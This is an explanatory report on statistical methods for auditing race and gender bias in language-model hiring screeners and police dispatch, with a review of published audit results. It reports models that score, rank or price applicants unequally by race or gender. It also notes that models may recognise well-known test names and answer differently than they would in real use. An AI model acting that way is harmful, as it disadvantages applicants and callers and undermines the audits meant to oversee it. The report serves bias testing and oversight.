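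In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo judged 24,024 pairs. Only the White name got a yes in 953 pairs, and only the Black name in 443. In the other 22,628, both names received the same decision. The gap in yes rates is (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points in favor of White names.

McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain the difference between b and c. If the name made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favor either name, like a coin toss. Of the 1,396 discordant pairs, about 698 should then favor the White name, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 37. The actual number was 255 higher. The test turns this comparison into a single statistic:

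χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

The 1 is a small correction for counts being whole numbers. Here the statistic is 509² / 1,396, or about 186. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, meaning a model with no preference would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. With fewer than about 25 discordant pairs, the formula is unreliable, and the tester should calculate the coin-toss probability directly. For example, if seven of eight discordant pairs favor the White name, the probability of a split at least that uneven in either direction is 7%.

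The test doesn't measure the size of the gap. If 953 and 443 had come from a million pairs, McNemar's statistic would still be 186, but the gap would be only 0.05 points. For the size, the tester needs an interval:

95% interval = gap ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

For GPT-3.5-turbo, this gives 1.82 to 2.43 points. Pairing makes the estimate more precise because differences in qualifications cancel out. A test of the same size with unrelated White and Black applicants would have a standard error about 1.7 times as large, and would need nearly three times as many applicants to be as precise.

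### Intervals clustered by file

McNemar's test and the interval above assume that the pairs are independent. Testers often make many pairs from one file, and the model's decisions on those pairs tend to be similar. Suppose a tester runs 10 résumés with 100 pairs of names each. One borderline résumé produces 30 discordant pairs in favor of White names and 10 in favor of Black names, and the other nine résumés produce none. The gap is 2 points, and McNemar's statistic is 9.0, which would be strong evidence if the pairs were independent. But all the discordant pairs come from one résumé, and another borderline résumé might have given the opposite result.

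To account for this, the tester first averages the differences within each file and then measures how much those averages vary between files. With G files and the same number of pairs for each:

standard error = (standard deviation of the file averages) / √G

In the example, one file has an average difference of 20 points and nine have zero. The average across the ten files is 2 points, and its standard error is also 2 points, so the test provides no good evidence of bias.

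The cluster bootstrap is another way to get such an interval. A computer draws a new set of files at random from the original set, allowing repeats, keeps all the pairs for each file it draws, and recalculates the gap. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Gao and colleagues made four pairs for each job posting, so they drew whole postings and repeated the draw 2,000 times. Their interval for GPT-3.5-turbo is also 1.82 to 2.43, so clustering made almost no difference. Clustering matters much more in a design like that of Vohra and Ravikiran, which has only 12 résumés and 40 names for each.

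Names also repeat across pairs, so if the model favors one of the White names, that name can affect hundreds of pairs. Drawing new sets of postings doesn't reveal this problem. Vohra and Ravikiran checked for it by leaving out each name in turn, and none of their main results moved by more than 0.02 standard deviations.

### Repeated runs at temperature zero

At temperature zero, running the same prompts again doesn't add independent evidence, because the outputs are mostly the same. Suppose 25 discordant pairs favor the White name and 15 favor the Black name. McNemar's statistic is 2.0, which is not significant. If the tester runs everything five times and counts each run as new data, the totals become 125 and 75, and the statistic rises to 12.0, which looks highly significant.

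In practice, temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. Vohra and Ravikiran note that two of the services they used added randomness they couldn't control. A few repeats are therefore worth running to measure how often the decision on the same file changes. Even at a higher temperature, where answers do vary, more runs only make the estimate for the same files more precise. The tester should average the repeats for each file and spend the rest of the budget on new files and names.

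### How many pairs a test needs

The number depends on the smallest gap the tester wants to detect, d, and the share of pairs that are discordant, p. For an 80% chance of finding the gap at the 5% significance level:

n = (1.96 × √p + 0.84 × √(p − d²))² / d²

With d = 0.01 and p = 0.06, close to the 5.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo, the calculation is (0.480 + 0.206)² / 0.0001, or about 4,700 pairs.

| Discordant pairs | Pairs needed for a 0.5-point gap | For a 1-point gap | For a 2-point gap |
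|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9,400 | 2,400 | 600 |
| 6% | 18,800 | 4,700 | 1,200 |
| 15% | 47,100 | 11,800 | 2,900 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many pairs. The test also needs more pairs when a larger share are discordant, because decisions that change in both directions make a small difference between the directions harder to detect. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, the discordant share ranged from about 2% to 15% depending on the model, so one sample size can't give equal precision for all models. A pilot with a few hundred pairs gives a rough estimate of p. The formula assumes that each pair comes from a different file, so a test that reuses files needs more pairs.

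### Testing many gaps at once

A tester who compares many models, groups and jobs will find some significant gaps by chance. If fourteen models have no bias, the probability that at least one shows a significant gap at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^14, or 51%. With 36 independent comparisons, it is 84%.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real gap. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, so with fourteen models, a result is significant only if its p-value is below 0.05 / 14 = 0.0036. Two of the fourteen racial gaps that Gao and colleagues measured, with p-values of 0.019 and 0.041, are significant without the correction but not with it.

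The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false finding, so it can miss real gaps when there are many comparisons. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones. The tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with 0.05 × rank / number of comparisons. The largest p-value that falls below its limit is significant, and so are all the smaller ones. In the same audit, the ninth-smallest p-value is 0.019, below its limit of 0.032, so it and the eight smaller ones are significant. The tenth is 0.041, above its limit of 0.036, and the rest also exceed their limits.

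Vohra and Ravikiran applied this method to 36 comparisons they had planned before collecting data, and none was significant. Planning matters because the correction has to count every comparison the tester tried. Someone who looks at 200 jobs and reports the five with the largest gaps should correct for all 200.

### Showing that there is no gap

A nonsignificant result doesn't show that the model treats both groups alike. Suppose a test of 200 pairs has six discordant pairs in each direction. The measured gap is zero, but the 95% interval runs from −3.4 to +3.4 points, so the true gap could still be larger than the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among large employers.

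To claim that no gap of a given size exists, the tester needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the data, the tester chooses a margin, m, which is the largest gap that would be too small to matter. The claim holds at the 5% level if the 90% interval lies entirely inside the margin:

−m < gap − 1.645 × SE and gap + 1.645 × SE < m

SE is the standard error, clustered by file. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method uses two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin, each at the 5% level.

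An equivalence test separates two models in the audit by Gao and colleagues that look equally neutral on a significance test. GPT-5.4-mini favored Black names by 0.14 points and GPT-oss-120b by 0.16, and neither gap is significant. With a margin of half a point, only GPT-5.4-mini passes the equivalence test. Its 90% interval runs from about −0.43 to +0.15, where negative numbers favor Black names, while the interval for GPT-oss-120b runs from −0.53 to +0.21 and extends past the margin.

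Choosing the margin requires a judgment about harm. Even a gap of half a percentage point means 5,000 fewer interviews for every million applicants from the disfavored group. The gap in human decisions would be too large a margin.

Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from an earlier study of charitable aid, which had found a penalty of 0.067 rank positions for one group. Their first hiring sample was too small to rule out a penalty of that size for Black applicants. After they added 600 sets of four applications, they could rule out any penalty larger than 0.052 positions. They disclose that they decided to add the data after seeing the first estimate, so the result is somewhat weaker than if they had fixed the sample size in advance. Their rankings for lending and triage were still too imprecise to support the same claim.

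### The selection-rate ratio and the four-fifths rule

Employers and regulators often divide the two rates instead of subtracting them:

selection-rate ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most favored group

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice disproportionately excludes a group (EEOC, 2024). The rule comes from guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

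The same gap can pass or fail depending on how selective the screener is. In this invented example, both screeners favor one group by 2 points:

| Screener | Most favored group | Other group | Gap | Ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60% | 58% | 2 points | 0.97 | Passes |
| Strict | 6% | 4% | 2 points | 0.67 | Fails |

The ratio reflects a real difference, since applicants from the less favored group lose a third of their chances with the strict screener and only a thirtieth with the lenient one. But it can make a lenient screener look less biased than it is. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted about 91% of the profiles, so its ratio is about 0.98, even though it rejected profiles with Black names roughly a quarter more often than those with White names. A baseline should report both rates, as well as the gap and the ratio.

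The rule isn't a significance test either. If each group in the strict example has 100 applicants, the difference is six people against four, which could easily be chance. Under the EEOC guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small, and a ratio above 0.8 may still count if the difference is both statistically and practically significant.

The rule's legal standing is also in doubt. In a June 9, 2026 opinion, the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines were unlawful and unconstitutional. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has removed references to them from its regulations. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind the guidelines' interpretive parts from January 2027. Testers can still calculate the ratio, but they shouldn't present 0.8 as a settled legal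 limit.

### New York's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-known rule that requires such ratios for hiring software. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it the first law of its kind in the country. Employers may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results.

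The city's 2023 rule, available in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), sets out the calculation. The auditor divides the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two by the highest rate in that set, which gives the impact ratio. The auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law sets no passing score, and Gaebler and colleagues point out that finding a disparity creates no legal obligations. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and only nineteen audits appeared in the law's first six months.

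The audit must normally use records of real applicants. It can use test data, such as matched pairs, only when there are too few records for a statistically significant audit. A ratio from real applicants is relevant to disparate impact, but it can't isolate how the tool responds to race, because the groups may differ in their qualifications. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from the real applications, the ratios barely changed, so the names did not produce them. The ratios also depended on the cutoff. Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White applicants if only a rating of 5 counted as selection, and worse if a 4 was enough, although the estimates were imprecise.

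For tools that give scores, the New York rule compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a gap among the top candidates. Suppose half of the men and half of the women score above the median, but the employer interviews only the top tenth, which includes 12% of the men and 8% of the women. The audit would report a ratio of women's rate to men's of 1.00, while the same ratio for interviews would be 0.67.

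Combining different jobs can also hide a gap. If a tool selects 60% of men and 40% of women for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for office jobs, the combined rates are equal when each group applies for both kinds of job in equal numbers. The rule lets auditors combine records from several employers, which makes hidden gaps more likely. Dunham (2026) reports in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* on a Stanford study in which hiring tools could pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role. To catch such cases, an auditor has to calculate the ratios separately for each job and at the cutoff the employer uses.

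## What hiring tests have found

When recent language models judge applications that differ only in race or gender, most tests find small gaps in favor of women and Black applicants. Human employers show the opposite racial gap. But Black men scored lower in one of the largest tests, and several models suggested lower pay for women. Gaps in opposite directions in different jobs can also average out to near zero.

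### Fourteen models and a yes-or-no question

The audit by Gao and colleagues most closely follows the field experiments on human employers. They drew 6,007 entry-level postings to match the mix of large firms that Kline and colleagues had studied, and dropped one for missing data. For gender, they compared men and women whose names signaled the same race, which gave 48,048 pairs. The table shows the gap in acceptance rates in percentage points and which group did better. An asterisk means the 95% interval includes zero.

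| Model | Release | Accepted (race test) | Racial gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | White +2.12 | Men +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | Black +0.35* | Women +5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | Black +0.61 | Women +1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | Black +3.01 | Women +0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | 52% | Black +0.16* | Women +0.53 |
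| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 40% | Black +0.37 | Women +0.03* |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | Black +0.16* | Women +0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | Black +1.04 | Women +2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 46% | Black +0.70 | Women +0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 58% | Black +0.40 | Not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 49% | Black +1.04 | Women +0.63 |
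| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | Black +0.14* | Men +0.11* |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | 53% | Black +0.67 | Women +0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | Black +1.60 | Women +0.67 |

(The paper dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, a year too early.)

Only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favored White names or men. Nine of the 13 newer models significantly favored Black names, and ten of the 12 newer models with gender results favored women. Most of these gaps are small. The median newer model favored Black names by 0.6 percentage points and women by about the same, or roughly six extra interviews per 1,000 applicants. The clearest exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which accepted about 28% of the women and 22% of the men. Its selection-rate ratio of 0.79 narrowly fails the four-fifths rule, which sets a minimum of 0.8.

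The audit provides little evidence about the strongest models. Eight of the fourteen models are small or cheap versions, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and none is a flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Gao and colleagues also switched off GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning, the working-out it normally does before answering. An employer who leaves the reasoning on might not get the same near-zero gaps.

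The audit's race and gender tests used the same prompt, postings and temperature, but their acceptance rates show an unexplained difference. GPT-oss-120b accepted 13% of the profiles in the race test and 45% in the gender test, while GPT-4o-mini accepted 48% and 57%. Something other than the names must have changed between the runs. That makes it risky to compare a model's racial gap with its gender gap, though it doesn't invalidate the gap within either test.

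### Ratings and scores

Gaebler and colleagues had models rate adapted applications from real candidates for teaching jobs. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. Mistral's models showed smaller racial gaps than the others. *Supplemental Material for “Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities”*, which accompanies the published version, lists eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral in the versions available in July 2024. In it, the researchers estimate that the rating gaps would change hiring rates by a few percentage points, with the largest differences at the strictest cutoffs.

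The researchers also checked whether one feature of their test had produced the result. In tests of GPT-3.5, they reworded the prompt four times, dropped the written summary that came before the rating, removed the interview transcripts, and replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. In another version, they told the model to follow federal guidelines against discrimination. The gaps varied modestly, but the general pattern remained after every change, so an employer can't assume that an equal-opportunity instruction will remove a gap.

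In the largest scoring test, *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues randomly assigned race and gender to about 361,000 invented résumés for entry-level jobs and had five models score them. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Women scored higher than men with similar experience, education and skills, but many of the models gave Black men lower scores. At a certain cutoff, the differences would change the chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

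An and colleagues could find the penalty for Black men because they examined race and gender together. An earlier version of the work, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), used only GPT-3.5. It compares Black women, White women and Black men separately with White men, using a regression on scores from 0 to 100. An average gap between Black and White applicants can hide a disadvantage for one of these groups. Suppose a model accepts 50% of White men, 48% of Black men, 52% of White women and 53% of Black women. With equal numbers in each group, the average racial gap is half a percentage point in favor of White applicants, although Black men are 2 percentage points behind White men.

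The racial gaps in the Gao audit are averages across men and women, so a model that favors Black names overall might still disfavor Black men. The profiles vary both race and gender, so the data could show whether Black men did worse than White men, but the published tables don't report results for each combination.

### Choosing between two candidates

In another design, the model chooses between two candidates. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models pairs of résumés, one with a male first name and one with a female first name, and found that the models favored the women.

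Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, gave models a similar choice on a much larger scale. They used government data on the skills, education and experience each job requires to build résumés for 177 occupations. A block near the top of every résumé stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status. Each model made 70,800 choices between candidates with different qualifications, and a regression separated the effect of each qualification from the effects of gender, race and disability.

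Wang and colleagues found that all 20 of the released models they tested favored women, and all but two favored Black candidates. On average, being a woman raised the odds of selection by 13%, and being Black raised them by 8%. Between two otherwise equal candidates, the models would choose a woman over a man about 53% of the time and a Black candidate over a White one about 52% of the time. The researchers estimate that the advantage for women is worth about as much as an extra year of education.

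One study found no sign of a penalty for Black men, which conflicts with the result from An and colleagues. In a regression that allowed for combinations of race and gender, Black men without a disability had about 10% better odds than similar White men. The two teams used different models, and one asked for scores while the other forced a choice, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflict. Neither result can rule out a penalty in another model, so anyone using a model to screen applicants should test that model for it.

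Models can also match résumés to a job posting without explicitly judging applicants. The system converts each text into a list of numbers and retrieves the résumés whose numbers are closest to the posting's. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* reports that some systems in a simulation of this method discriminated significantly by gender and race, especially against Black men. A finding that chatbots favor Black applicants therefore doesn't rule out bias against them in retrieval software.

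### Gaps that cancel out across jobs

In November 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published *Automating Inequality?*, a study of gender bias in how language models write and judge résumés. The six models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, both stronger than any Anthropic or OpenAI model in the Gao audit. The other four were Grok 4.1, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek 3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B (also in the Gao audit). The models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 American occupations, with 60 from each model for each occupation. The study's registration, Elass (2024), in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, planned three conditions, in which the model is told that the job seeker is a woman, told that the job seeker is a man, or told nothing about gender.

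The models wrote different résumés for men and women. As Antipov reports in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (2026), women's résumés more often emphasized friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. The researchers then removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, but a separate program they trained could still guess whether each résumé was for a man or a woman with 81% accuracy.

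When the models scored the résumés, the average gender gap across all jobs was close to zero. But women scored about 2.7% lower than men in jobs where women make up less than 10% of workers, and higher by about the same amount in jobs where women make up more than 80%. In a simulated first screening for the most male-dominated jobs, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to make the shortlist.

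When the researchers changed only the applicant's stated gender on the same document, the scores still changed. The wording also had a separate effect. A woman who uses a model to write her résumé for a mostly male job could therefore be disadvantaged by both the description of her experience and the evaluation of it. Giving the model more detail about the applicant's education and work made the résumés less stereotyped but did not remove the bias in scoring.

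This kind of cancellation has also appeared outside the United States and with other kinds of software. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) had a language model score more than 14,000 artificial Mexican résumés, changing only the name and reported gender. Truck drivers' résumés scored higher when presented as men's, while those of nurses and primary school teachers scored higher when presented as women's. Bommasani and colleagues (2026) studied real applicants and found that combining results across positions hid gaps within individual positions. The hiring tool they examined was not a language model, so their result concerns how to calculate gaps, not how chatbots behave.

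Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, argues in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that cancellation explains why earlier studies disagreed. It probably explains some of the disagreement. Gaebler and colleagues found that models favor women, but they tested only teaching, where most workers are women, and might have found the opposite for mechanics. However, most teachers are not Black, Hispanic or Asian, so the same reasoning doesn't explain the higher ratings those groups received.

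The models that looked neutral in the Gao audit may also have had biases that cancelled out. Gemini 2.5 Flash made different decisions for the man and the woman in 3,759 of 48,048 pairs, favoring the man in 1,873 and the woman in 1,886. The names may have tipped close decisions more or less at random, or the model may have favored men for some jobs and women for others. Gao and colleagues selected postings by words such as "analyst", "coordinator" and "assistant", and these jobs probably differ a good deal in their share of women. A breakdown by occupation would show which explanation is right.

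### Pay, advice and summaries

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) changed only the names on résumés and found that the models were more likely to hire women and rated their qualifications higher, but recommended lower pay for them.

The PNAS study also found a gender gap in recommended pay. When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models recommended 1.6% less for women on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations where the real pay gap is especially wide, the difference reached about $186. When names were the only cue to gender, five of the six models still recommended less for women in those occupations, but GPT 5.4 tended to recommend more for women.

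The difference may arise partly because a hiring question is about what an employer ought to do, while a salary question is partly about what the market pays. A model that has learned about real pay gaps could reproduce them in an answer meant as a neutral estimate. This can still cause harm. Antipov notes that a woman who takes the figure for an objective valuation may ask for less in an interview, not knowing that the model would have suggested more to a man.

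The same distinction helps explain an older result. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) asked GPT-4 and other models for advice involving a named person, such as what to offer when negotiating over a car. The advice tended to disadvantage people with names associated with women and racial minorities, and names associated with Black women got the worst results. Many of the questions required a guess about how other people would behave, and someone who believes the world is biased could give a biased answer without approving of that bias. Adding a relevant number to the prompt, such as an estimate of the item's value, largely removed the gaps. Résumé tests usually provide much more information about the person, which may be another reason their results differ.

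In many companies, a recruiter reads a model's summary of an applicant and then makes the decision. Nghiem and colleagues (2026) found that the facts in such summaries stayed stable across groups, while the evaluative wording varied at the extremes. Comparing average tone could miss this. If a model calls most applicants "experienced" regardless of race but calls a few "exceptional", mainly from one group, the averages will barely differ, but those few may get most of the interviews.

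### Why the studies disagree

GPT-3.5 offers the most useful comparison because different teams got opposite results from it. Gao and colleagues found that it favored White names and men, while Gaebler and colleagues found that it favored minorities and women. The model's age probably doesn't explain the difference by itself. Gaebler and colleagues used a version from January 2024. Gao and colleagues date theirs to May 2023 but don't give a version number, so it could be older than the January 2024 version or the same one.

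The application files and the questions differed much more. The Gaebler team gave the model a real résumé and an interview transcript and asked for a summary followed by a rating, while the Gao team gave it a short structured profile and asked for a single word. The summary and the transcript probably don't explain the different results, because the Gaebler result persisted when the team removed either one. The acceptance rate is a more promising explanation. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of the profiles in the Gao audit, so the names could matter only for the profiles it was least likely to accept. A model might favor Black applicants among strong candidates and still be more likely to reject them among weak ones.

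There is some evidence for such a difference. Wang and colleagues found that the advantage for women was smaller when a résumé listed no work experience, with a log-odds coefficient of 0.096 instead of 0.136. They suggest that the models fill in missing information with lower expectations of the disadvantaged group, as human evaluators sometimes do. But women still had an advantage, so this effect would have to be much stronger in GPT-3.5-turbo to explain its preference for White names and men.

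Results also depend on how a study signals race or gender. Wang and colleagues stated both explicitly, which might lead a model to take discrimination into account, whereas a name might not. In the PNAS study, replacing an explicit statement with a name reversed the direction of GPT 5.4's pay gap in some occupations. Dialect is an even subtler cue, and models can respond to it very differently.

The conflict between the PNAS study and Wang and colleagues over mostly male jobs is harder to explain. In the PNAS study, women scored lower than men in these jobs. Wang and colleagues estimate that even in the occupations with the smallest share of women, women have about 10% better odds for a job with average pay and employment. Both teams stated the applicant's gender, and both included Llama 3.3 70B. One remaining difference is that the tested models wrote the PNAS résumés, using stereotyped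 wording, while Wang and colleagues used descriptions that GPT-4o wrote without knowing the candidate's gender. But changing only the stated gender also affected the PNAS scores, so wording can't fully explain the conflict. Comparing scores and forced choices on the same résumés would help, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

Some tests, such as Vohra and Ravikiran's, find no clear gap. Most of the gaps above are so small that a smaller test could easily miss them.

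### Did training overcorrect an earlier bias?

A popular explanation for the gaps in favor of women and Black applicants is that models learn from human writing to prefer men and White people, and companies overcorrect when they train the models further to remove that preference. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *JobFair*, a benchmark for scoring résumés, reported significant bias against men and called the problem "overdebiasing". Gao and colleagues also interpret their results as overcorrection, suggesting that OpenAI's models went from favoring White names in 2023 to favoring Black names in 2024, then approached neutrality in 2026 as training methods matured.

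The evidence for the earlier bias is thin. In the Gao audit, it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5-turbo, which had already gone through the kind of training meant to remove bias, so it doesn't show what a model is like before that training. A 2023 study by Veldanda and colleagues detected no racial or gender bias, though Gao and colleagues criticize its design. Gaebler and colleagues tested a set of models that generally rated women above men, and the set included two from 2023, Claude 2 and Claude Instant.

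OpenAI's models may have become more neutral, but there is no general return to racial neutrality. In the Gao audit, the average racial gap in favor of Black names was 1.0 points among the four models released in 2024 and 0.9 points among the four released in 2026. The newest model, GLM-5.1, has the second-largest racial gap. The average gender gap did shrink between the two groups, from 2.3 points in favor of women to 0.3 points.

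Gao and colleagues offer another argument for a common cause, reporting that models favoring Black names also tend to favor women, as they would if the same training had shifted both preferences. The correlation between their published gaps is about 0.3 across the 13 models with both results, but it falls to about −0.1 without GPT-3.5-turbo, so the two preferences appear to be unrelated among the newer models. Claude 3 Haiku has by far the largest gap in favor of women but no significant racial gap, while Llama-3.1-8B has the largest gap in favor of Black names and an unremarkable gender gap.

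Wang and colleagues ran a more direct test, comparing ten models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families before and after the further training. The base models, which had only learned to predict text, already slightly favored women and Black candidates. The further training increased both advantages about fivefold. This is good evidence that the training strengthens these preferences, but it contradicts the idea of overcorrection in the strict sense, because the base models had no bias against women or Black people to correct.

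The fivefold increase also looks less dramatic next to the other results. The table shows how much each characteristic raised the log-odds of selection in the ten pairs. I calculated the last two columns from the published coefficients.

| Characteristic | Base models | After further training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | 0.026 | 0.126 | 5.0 times |
| Being Black | 0.019 | 0.096 | 5.1 times |
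| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 4.5 times |
| One more year of experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 4.3 times |
| Higher general skills (one standard deviation) | 0.074 | 0.304 | 4.1 times |
| Higher grades (one standard deviation) | 0.142 | 0.496 | 3.5 times |
| Having the job's technology skills | 0.088 | 0.295 | 3.4 times |

Everything on the résumé had a larger effect on the choices of instruction-tuned models than on those of base models. Base models haven't learned to follow instructions, and their choices here were close to random. If a model chose at random in four cases out of five and judged the candidates in the fifth, all of its coefficients would be about a fifth as large as if it had judged every case. Most of the fivefold increase could therefore come from the model learning to do the task at all. Measured in years of education, the advantage for women rose only from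 1.2 to 1.3 years, and the advantage for Black candidates from 0.9 to 1.0.

That general increase may not be the whole effect, because the weights on gender and race grew somewhat more than the weight on any qualification. The penalty for disabled candidates grew only 2.5 times, so it fell from the equivalent of 1.6 years of education to 0.9. Relative to qualifications, all three disadvantaged groups gained, as you would expect if the training nudged models to treat such groups more favorably. This effect is much weaker than "fivefold" suggests, and it differs from Wang and colleagues' interpretation that training worsened the penalty for disability.

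Such a nudge could plausibly come from the training data. OLMo 3 is the only family in the study whose further training data are fully public. Wang and colleagues had language models classify the 110,295 safety examples in those data and checked samples of the labels against human judgments. About 5% to 6% of the examples mention gender or race, and some argue for the equal standing of a group. Examples that argue for equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer for disability than for race. These differences are consistent with the results, but nobody has yet retrained the model without those examples to see whether the preferences disappear.

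A prompt can make a model overcorrect. According to Carrasco Farré, a request for gender neutrality in the PNAS study changed almost nothing, while an instruction to favor women raised women's scores by more than 20%. If one sentence can do this, training might too, although a company's training examples are unlikely to contain such a blunt instruction.

Other mechanisms could produce the same gaps without any attempt to correct a bias. A model may infer that someone who earned the same credentials despite more obstacles is more able. Wang and colleagues found that the models did give women and Black candidates more credit for the same general skills and work experience. Human employers sometimes reason this way, so a model could learn to do so from ordinary text, and further training could then strengthen the tendency. The text may also already contain a preference for women. The international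 review of human hiring experiments that Wang and colleagues use for comparison found a 4% advantage for female applicants.

Newer models may also recognize the test. Gao and colleagues took their applicant names from two of the best-known experiments on hiring discrimination, and articles about those experiments are probably in the training data. A model that associates "Lakisha" on a résumé with a study of racism may answer differently than it would when assessing a real applicant.

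A tester could separate these explanations by running the same résumés through an open model at each stage of its training, once with the famous names and once with equally distinctive names that have never appeared in an experiment. If the preference appears only after the model is trained on the safety examples, overcorrection or something close to it becomes much more likely. If it appears only with the famous names, it is probably an artifact of the test.

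## What tests of policing and court decisions have found

There is much less evidence on decisions about crime than on hiring, where one study scored about 361,000 résumés. For American policing and courts, the known tests that change only a suspect's race consist mainly of five emergency calls, 20 police reports and one vendor's check of its own product. That count leaves out tests that signal race through dialect. There is more evidence on gender, but most of it comes from Chinese court cases and from arguments that people posted online.

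### The emergency call

In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, to decide how urgently police should respond to emergency calls. Each model read the transcript of an invented 911 call and chose one of five priority levels, adapted from a system that American call centers use. Level 1 needs no officer, level 4 is for violence that is in progress or has just occurred, and level 5 is for rare dangers that need specialists. The researchers instructed the models to judge only by the incident.

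The test has 15 scenarios, five each for religious appearance, gender and race. Every scenario has two versions that differ in one cue. The team ran each version 30 times per model in English and in Mandarin Chinese, producing 19,800 outputs. They set the temperature to zero and varied only the caller's opening and closing words, using ten pairs of phrases three times each. Each set of 30 runs therefore contains only about ten different prompts. The published p-values are probably too small because the team calculated them as if all 30 runs were independent.

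The table shows the race and gender gaps in priority levels, averaged over the eleven models. The gender gaps are the female version minus the male version, and the racial gaps are "Black man" minus no stated race. An asterisk marks a gap that isn't significant at the 5% level.

| Cue | Call | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's gender | Followed home at night | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Victim's gender | Screams heard, neighbor bruised the next day | +0.09 | +0.20 |
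| Victim's gender | Underwear stolen from a laundry room | near 0* | +0.17 |
| Attacker's gender | One person hitting another in the street | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker's gender | Hostage-taking in a gym | near 0* | near 0* |
| Suspect's race | Caller followed home by a man | −0.22 | −0.11* |
| Suspect's race | Drunk, aggressive man outside a bar | +0.12 | +0.06* |
| Suspect's race | Bicycle stolen overnight | −0.03* | +0.02* |
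| Suspect's race | Street fight | near 0 | near 0 |
| Suspect's race | Stabbings in a park | near 0 | near 0 |

Whether a cue mattered depended mostly on how clear the call was. In the six scenarios with violence in progress (two of them about religious appearance), the models chose level 4 almost regardless of who was involved. The average gap, ignoring direction, was 0.015 levels in those scenarios and 0.207 in the other nine, which were ambiguous. All 34 cases in which a model's gap reached half a level came from those nine. An agency that tested a model only on fights and stabbings would therefore find little or no bias, and would learn little about how the model treats a report of someone loitering. Hiring tests have the same problem with clear-cut cases.

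Human dispatchers also do worse on less clear calls. Guey and colleagues cite a study of 515,155 police calls in which dispatchers correctly classified 93% of in-progress incidents and 83% of the rest.

In the gender tests, models gave a call higher priority when the victim was a woman. In the scenario about being followed home, no model did the reverse in either language. The design can hardly test how models treat female attackers, though the paper describes those results as mixed. Both scenarios with a female attacker involve violence in progress, where no cue made much difference, and the three ambiguous scenarios used to test gender all have a female victim. To test whether models take female suspects less seriously, a tester would need an ambiguous call about one, such as a woman trying car doors at night.

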